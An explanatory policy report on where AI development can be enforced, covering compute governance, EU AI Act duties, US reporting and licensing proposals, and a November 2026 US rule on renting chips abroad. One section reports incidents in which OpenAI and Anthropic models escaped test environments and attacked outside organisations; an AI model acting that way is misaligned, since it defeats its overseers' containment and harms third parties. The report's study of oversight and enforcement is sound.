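# Which AI enforcement points bind firms, rogue groups and states

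## Three kinds of actor and the points where AI development can be stopped

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements meant to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Most of it concerns products already on the market, such as chatbots and hiring software. A smaller part concerns development, the training of new and more capable models. The European Union already places legal duties on companies that train the largest models, and some researchers want governments to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

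No government can watch every person with a computer, but it can enforce rules at a step that AI development requires and few parties control, such as the sale of specialised chips. Such a step is an enforcement point, or chokepoint. It *binds* an actor who must either comply there or face consequences severe enough to deter or seriously delay the project. A licence requirement may bind a listed company but have little effect on a military laboratory abroad.

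### Why enforcement aims at computing power

Training a modern model takes data, algorithms, compute (the computing power that runs the calculations) and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these inputs to govern, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies supply it. Most later work on the subject starts from this argument.

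Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A leading model trains on thousands of specialised chips, and the data centre that houses them can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can photograph such a building, and its owner needs permits and a power supply to open it. However, an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal which computations run in it.

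Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A developer has to own chips or rent time on them, and a chip running one customer's work cannot run another's at the same time. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Sastry and colleagues worry that rules against the spread of information would mostly burden law-abiding people, while foreign or criminal actors carried on as before.

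Regulators can also count chips and look up their speed, which gives them a quantity to base rules on. Nobody has a comparable unit for talent. A few companies dominate the supply of chips. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits.

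The argument has two weaknesses. Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. Training may also become harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines spread across continents, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with the best models.

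Chokepoints also depend on politics, because they bind actors only when governments choose to use them. The scarce suppliers are in a handful of countries, whose governments can change policy. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of the AI Diffusion Rule, an American rule on worldwide chip exports. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping other chip controls.

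### From the chip factory to the released model

The first enforcement point is the export of chipmaking machines. A government that controls these exports can slow any country that wants its own chip industry, and American restrictions on China already cover ASML's machines. The second is chip manufacturing. TSMC chooses whose designs it manufactures, so a government with influence over TSMC can keep a forbidden customer from having advanced chips made there.

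The enforcement point for the sale of finished chips is the export control, a rule that goods may not go to certain places or users without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) shows how many conditions a government can attach to a sale. Exporters may apply to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and BIS decides case by case. An independent American laboratory must first test samples, shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. These checks take place before the chips leave. A buyer could later pass the chips on to a forbidden user or country, which is called diversion, and Ansari points out that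 export controls do not themselves provide a way to detect it.

Most chips end up in data centres, where a government can require owners to register, meter their electricity use or admit inspectors. There are few large owners. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch does not count smuggled chips as Chinese compute, so the figures are least informative about the owners enforcers would most like to find. An American executive order of 2023 required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

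According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own very little of the compute they use and rent it from cloud companies, which makes the cloud an enforcement point in its own right. The usual tool is the know-your-customer check, which requires a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes cloud providers as potential securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. Curl and Rozenshtein add that providers can act at once, cutting off an account as a bank freezes one, and that their billing systems already measure what each customer uses. However, a customer whom one provider turns away can split the work among several others or go to a provider in another country. Because customers can go abroad, BIS (2026) extended its controls in November to chips that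 customers use remotely through data centres in third countries.

The developer is the most familiar target of regulation. Laws can require it to test models, report accidents or publish its safety plans, and some researchers propose a licence for any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. Fines and court orders enforce these duties.

After that, there may be no further point at which to stop development. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and no authority can recall the copies. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did, so Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on detectability. If thieves take a closed model's parameters, those copies can't be recalled either. This is the main reason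 for acting earlier, but earlier controls can also restrict harmless work. Chip controls, for example, affect climate models as well as weapons programmes.

### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. European law sets its threshold for the largest models at 10^25 FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second. The H100 performs 989 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise. American export rules multiply speed (in trillions) by bit length, so that a seller cannot make a chip look more or less powerful by choosing a different number format. The result is called total processing performance (TPP), and for the H100 it is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed, so it has the same TPP and falls under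 the limit of 21,000 that BIS set for its case-by-case reviews.

H100-equivalents express the computing power of any collection of chips as a number of H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate them from TPP, so a chip at the BIS limit counts as about 1.3 H100s (21,000 ÷ 15,824). Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds instead. Neither method accounts for memory, which also affects how useful a chip is.

An H100 at full speed performs 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take roughly 117,000 chip-days, or 117 days on a thousand H100s. Real clusters fall well short of full speed. At half speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, the run would take about eight months.

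A thousand chips is a tiny share of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s, so a thousand H100s need about 1.3 megawatts, perhaps as much as a thousand American homes. A large warehouse could hide a cluster of that size. Compute is therefore easy to detect at the scale of the leading companies, but much harder to detect at the scale where some legal duties begin.

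### Firms, groups and states

What an enforcement point can do to an actor depends on what the actor stands to lose and what it can do without.

A *law-abiding firm* is a company with assets, staff and customers within reach of courts that can punish it, whatever its motives for obeying the law. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary legal enforcement needs identifiable defendants inside a jurisdiction, and a large AI company is very easy to identify. It also needs customers and, usually, rented compute. The certainty of punishment deters far better than its severity, so a huge fine that nobody expects to pay has little effect.

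A *rogue group* is a non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation or criminal gang, that is willing to break the law and has neither chip production nor a state to protect it. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter these groups, and they have no reputation with regulators to protect. But they have to buy or rent what they cannot make. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore think controls on chips and cloud services are most valuable where the courts cannot reach the end user.

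The third actor, a *determined state*, is a government willing to accept heavy losses and break promises to continue prohibited development. It makes its own laws, so a licence requirement binds its laboratories only if the government wants it to. It may also make its own chips, though not necessarily enough of them. The Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* forecasts that even the peak output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will fall well short of Chinese demand. Only other states can deprive a determined state of trade, allies and military security.

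Ansari sorts adversaries along much the same lines and sets a different standard for each. Against companies and non-state groups, a safeguard in a chip succeeds if getting round it costs more than complying. That standard is unachievable against a state, whose laboratories can take a chip apart, so Ansari asks only that tampering leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. The non-state groups in Ansari's middle tier are harder to stop than the rogue groups defined above, because they are well resourced and operate in countries that leave them alone, which gives them some of the advantages of a state.

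Go-betweens complicate these categories further. A trading company that buys servers lawfully and ships them on to a foreign government is a firm on paper, with an address and a bank account, and a court may be able to close it down. But the government behind it loses only one supplier and can find another. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, a licence requirement for advanced chips covers any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule depends on the seller being able to identify the parent, and hiding the parent is a large part of a go-between's business.

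### The claim under test

These definitions lead to a common claim in AI policy debates that developer licences and cloud checks bind law-abiding firms, supply controls bind rogue groups, and only treaties with verification, the means by which the parties check on one another, bind states. The claim is plausible, but any part of it could be wrong. Firms can move work to countries with laxer rules, and a small group might need too little compute for supply controls to affect it. A state might cheat without inspectors noticing, or chip controls might constrain it more than the claim allows.

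Each control has to be judged by whom it stopped and who got past it. AI is too young a field to offer much evidence on terrorists or on governments that break treaties, so the best evidence on them comes from chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards. The record is lopsided in every field, because prosecutors publish their cases against the smugglers they catch, while buyers who gave up and smugglers who succeeded leave no such record.

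## Legal duties on AI developers in Europe and the United States

Rules on AI developers differ most in whether a company can keep working when the government does nothing. Under a duty to report or test, the company tells the authorities about its model and continues its work. Some laws also let officials order the company to stop, but it can continue until they do. Under a licensing rule, the work is illegal until a regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the company. Most AI law now in force in Europe and the United States consists of duties to report and test.

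### Europe's threshold

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. When a developer trains one with more than 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could harm people on a large scale across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

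If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need permission to train or sell the model.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, and losing the European market might well cost it more.

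### The first test of the European rules

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests under the Act, the Commission asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

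The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. It may open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over the incidents because both took place during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

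The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which could include an agent hacking a real company, although that clause seems to be aimed at deliberate field trials. The exemption also ends when a product goes on sale, so it matters whether the companies were already selling the models that escaped. But the text explicitly exempts testing, and a company facing a fine of 3% of turnover would have a strong reason to go to court. If the lawyers are right, the strictest European rules do not apply during the stage when these models escaped.

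Both companies publicly disclosed the breaches themselves, so the inquiry tests whether the Commission can punish a firm that admits to an incident. It provides little evidence about whether the Commission could discover an incident that a firm kept quiet.

### American reporting rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered large computing clusters, also placed duties on developers. Its threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. A training run that size would occupy ten thousand H100s at full speed for about four months. Developers planning such runs had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protections for the model's parameters and the model's safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data. The order gave officials no power to refuse a run.

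A president can revoke an executive order alone, and President Trump revoked Biden's on his first day in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The developers were as easy to find and punish as before, but the government no longer wanted their reports.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is harder to cancel because it is a statute. It also applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, who must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protects employees who raise concerns. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*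 (2026) compares with California's. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and a developer that meets these requirements can train and release any model under these laws.

### Who needs a licence today

The EU, the United States and China do not require a company to get a licence before it starts a large training run. China has the most formal approval process, but it applies to public release rather than training. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In practice, the company cannot launch the service until officials are satisfied, and much of their review concerns political content. The rule does not cover models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese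 laboratory can train a model of any size without this regulator's approval.

The United States has a similar but less formal arrangement. In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give security agencies early access to their most capable models. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

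About a week later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about its Fable 5 model (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic disabled the models (Wheatley 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). Before the end of June, the government allowed some American companies access to Mythos, another Anthropic model (Albergotti and Smith 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

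By July, Trump administration officials were choosing which companies could use new models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases. In August, the administration finished a framework for testing models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and said outsiders could not tell which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

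This episode is the clearest example of a government stopping a law-abiding firm. Officials used an old trade power, without needing a new AI statute, and the company complied within days. They stopped the distribution of finished models, but nothing in these reports suggests that they restricted training.

### The bills before Congress

Several 2026 proposals would put these powers into law. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines reporting duties with a stop order. It covers models above 10^26 FLOP, and its duties grow with a developer's revenue and spending. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator to check their safety measures continuously.

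The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the stop order would work. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

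Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. It defines a catastrophe similarly, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators who had examined the model, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

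Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, since the government had shut off its models four months earlier. Hashim, a critic of the draft bill, concedes this and says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to let an official with a grudge shut off a developer's model without a court hearing, or to leave a dangerous model in use until a judge rules. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

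By December the proposals had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of these three bills would. MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

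The Ban Superintelligence Act, supported by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is the proposal that comes closest to licensing training. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and could redefine that term as the technology changed. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and the department could ban individual employees from the industry for ten years.

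| Proposal | Main requirement | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic draft (October) | Checks by self-certified evaluators | The developer can train and release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Safety framework, yearly audit, licensed evaluators for the largest developers | The developer can train and release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing against federal safety standards | The developer can train, but a model must meet the standards before release |
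| MONITOR Act | Government approval of each advanced model | The developer can train but not release |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Permit for work on advanced AI | The developer can do neither |

None of these proposals is law.

### Why firms comply

Fines are only a small part of the explanation. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial to a company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Such a company spends $1 million in less than three hours. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for defying a stop order is large enough to matter, since it would come to $3.65 billion over a year.

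A large developer complies mainly because a government can reach its assets, staff and customers. Its employees can testify or report a violation, and few would risk prison to help their employer finish a model. Executives who sign false statements can personally face charges. The threat of losing a market works faster than a fine. Anthropic, for example, gave way in June when the government restricted where its models could go.

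Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards a month later. These promises are weak because they are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Still, they show how much these companies value good relations with the government.

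### Where firms slip through

Much of the law takes effect when a company releases a model, but the company can use the model internally for months before that. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not apply while a company used a model to write code or help design the next one. SB 53, however, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of the risks they find in internal use, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a developer used a model internally. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders would also cover internal use, but officials would first have to learn that something was wrong.

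Moving abroad does not exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever they trained it. A developer can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers. A requirement to hold a licence for training is easier to avoid, because a company could train in a country without one and sell the finished model elsewhere. A government could ban models trained without a licence, but it would need to know where and how the company had trained them.

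Companies can also change the rules. Both the Anthropic draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced the state laws on frontier AI with a single federal regime. Some developers have good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, but a single regime would remove duties that already bind them. Lobbying can also shape the details. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the regulator to raise the 10^26 compute threshold but not to lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

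### Licensing and the advantage of large companies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. Critics saw this as a market leader asking for protection from its rivals. Applying for a license would cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which already has lawyers. Delay would also hurt newcomers more, because they have no older product bringing in money while they wait. The regulator would depend on the leading companies for much of its expertise and might come to see the industry as they do.

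Supporters of licensing reply that penalties come too late once a model has leaked, and that fines and lawsuits deter a company too little because it cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. A licence also makes the developer, who knows the model best, produce evidence that it is safe, whereas under a stop order officials have to find the danger themselves, possibly within a few days.

A high threshold partly answers the objection. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million hours on H100s at half their peak speed, which would cost more than $110 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A company that can pay for that can also afford an application. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case for tying duties to spending, which the Office of Representative Obernolte says lets smaller companies build products instead of dealing with red tape. But a threshold high enough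 to spare newcomers also exempts dangerous projects that are cheap to run.

The danger of favouritism is harder to remove. An official who decides which models a company may release, and to whom, can reward friends and punish critics, and a company refused under the secret framework of 2026 has few grounds for complaint. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help. Fewer companies are easier to supervise, however, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that measures to spread AI development more widely can make enforcement harder. The entrenchment objection therefore applies more strongly to the American government's current control of releases than to a published licensing rule for the very largest training runs.

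Any licensing requirement depends on the regulator finding out who trains without a licence. A developer that never applies still needs thousands of chips, and if it rents them, the cloud provider is best placed to notice.

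## The American rule of November 2026 on chips rented through foreign data centres

Cloud providers have also been the weak point of American chip controls. An export control restricts where a chip may go, but a customer who rents a chip never imports it. The customer sends code and data to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, the chips there train a model, and the customer downloads it. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia H100 could therefore rent thousands of them abroad.

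BIS created this gap itself. It advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice had little bearing on AI until October 2022, when the United States began to restrict AI chips. In an early case described in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the Chinese company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Companies later built data centres across South-east Asia that could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026).

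### Earlier attempts to close the gap

President Biden's 2023 executive order called for American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for this purpose in January 2024. That December, The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) raised the possibility of a revised version within weeks, but Biden left office without a final rule. The proposal would have covered foreign customers of every nationality, but a Chinese laboratory could have avoided it by using a provider with no American connection.

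The House of Representatives then passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). It still needed to pass the Senate, where a version had sponsors from both parties.

The administration acted under existing export law. BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, while investigators were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. The rule took effect three days later, and the public could comment only afterwards. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, though BIS has to enforce it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a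 fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

### What the rule requires

BIS still licenses chips rather than cloud services themselves, but whether a chip needs a licence now depends partly on who will use it.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. Knowledge in American export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to find out. The rule also covers indirect access, so a provider cannot avoid it by going through a reseller. BIS reviews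 applications case by case and may approve some of them.

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The chips' seller needs a licence if it knows of the plan. If the Malaysian company instead signs up the subsidiary a year after delivery, the Malaysian company needs the licence, because the change of use counts as a new transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. American export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here.

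Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue serving them without one "face future export restrictions". The threat works best against a data centre that expects to buy more American chips.

Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. This applies whoever the final user is, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt as long as suppliers report the shipments, which Stan says they must do monthly, but they must still follow the rule on Chinese customers. Amazon can therefore build a data centre in Singapore without one of the new country licences, but it cannot rent a large part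 of it to ByteDance without asking BIS.

The rule on Chinese customers exempts commercial recommendation systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories if the designers are in countries that need a licence. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

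### What 12,000,000 TPP can compute

A "significant" volume of compute is anything above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. These would fill about 95 eight-chip servers, draw a little under a megawatt and, at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, cost about $13 million a year to rent. It takes fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Figures from the Institute for Progress (2026) imply that Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, which has the same TPP as an H100, so about 330 B200s would be enough.

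Dividing the total by 16 gives the speed on 16-bit numbers, whichever chips make it up:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

At full speed, these chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year. Real training runs get much less. At 40 percent use the total is 9.5 × 10^24, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. A Chinese company renting as many chips as it can without needing a licence would therefore take about a year to reach the European threshold, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 53.

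This threshold is low by the standards of the leading companies. The Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that Sastry and colleagues describe is 26 times as large. But the American threshold limits how many chips a customer uses at once, while the European and Californian thresholds count the total compute that goes into a model. A customer can therefore stay below the American threshold for two years and do twice as much computing as in one.

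A customer might also split the work across sites. BIS adds together "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system, including over digital connections. An operator therefore can't get round the rule by putting 500 chips in each of four connected buildings. Sites without such links count separately, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for Chinese customers separate from the rest. On that reading, a company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence.

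Training a large model across the ten sites would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. If the customer connected the sites itself, they might well count as linked, but no single operator could see the connection. Running a finished model is much easier to divide up, since each user's request can go to a different site. This may be one reason the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them overseas, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

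### What a cloud provider can check

The rule makes private companies responsible for identifying their customers. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board, and banks must watch for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving cloud providers a similar position in AI regulation, with four roles.

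As *securers*, providers would protect their customers' models, data and algorithms from theft, and guard the data centres against attacks that could shut down essential services. As *record keepers*, they would log who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace a dangerous model to the people who made it. As *verifiers*, they would also check customers' identities and some of their activities. They could confirm, for example, that a developer had reported a training run above a legal threshold. As *enforcers*, they would act on the results by refusing compute to an unlicensed developer or shutting down a system that broke the rules.

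How well a provider could do this depends on what it can see. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider estimate how much compute a job uses and distinguish training from running a finished model. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot tell what kind of data the customer is training on or whether they ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues suggest more research on "confidential computing", which might let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data.

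The November rule relies mainly on verification and enforcement, and the verification is mostly about ownership. A data centre has to find out whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customer, but it does not have to know what a French or Indian customer is training. Heim and colleagues had in mind a broader system in which providers would check customers at home as well as abroad against AI safety rules.

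The kind of work does matter under the exemption for recommendation systems. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, needs a great deal of compute to choose which videos to show, and it also develops large language models. Both can run on the same chips. A provider that sees only billing records and the general type of workload might struggle to tell a recommendation system from a chatbot in training. A company with a real recommendation business could easily claim that its chatbot training was recommendation work, so the exemption will be hard to police unless customers let providers see more of their work.

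### The argument over the rule

Supporters of the rule point out that American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was, but the company could easily avoid this requirement by renting the same chips. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Months before the rule appeared, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not get chips shipped to them. BIS also argues that models trained on rented chips could help a foreign military develop weapons or a foreign intelligence service run cyber-attacks.

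Companies that sell compute object to both the cost and the way the government acted. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce skipped the usual notice and comment. Morrison Foerster regards BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers as "contestable". Providers who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 could face penalties if BIS treats those earlier arrangements as violations. Morrison Foerster also encourages companies to comment on the 12,000,000 threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together.

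Singapore objects to being treated as a risk. Its ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean firms. Garekar describes a two-tier market in which local and other non-American operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not, and warns that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Every data centre in Singapore will also have to audit who owns its clients. The objection is fair, because a Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for each shipment, while an American competitor in Singapore does not. BIS would answer that American companies are easier to supervise, which is true, but the exemption also benefits American industry.

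The rule also fits poorly with the rest of American policy. BIS already lets exporters apply to sell H200s to China itself. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap on those sales would allow up to 850,000 chips, about 1,100 times the threshold for renting. It is hard to see why 800 rented chips in Malaysia should worry the government more than hundreds of thousands in China, although an American official could defend both policies on the grounds that each lets BIS choose who gets the chips.

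A better argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad is that a provider can see how much compute a tenant uses and can cut the tenant off, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a chip in a Chinese data centre. A rule that drives laboratories back to China removes that control. But American law had not required foreign providers to pass records of this use to the United States, so Washington was making little use of the information it has now given up. The loss would have been greater if the 2024 proposal had become law and covered foreign providers.

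### Who has to comply

The rule binds companies that sell or rent out compute and will need more American chips. Because of Nvidia's market share, that means almost every large data-centre operator outside China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in the weeks after the rule appeared, more than two months before the deadline for existing services. Some of that business may go ahead later with a licence, but delays and cancellations on this scale suggest that companies expect to comply.

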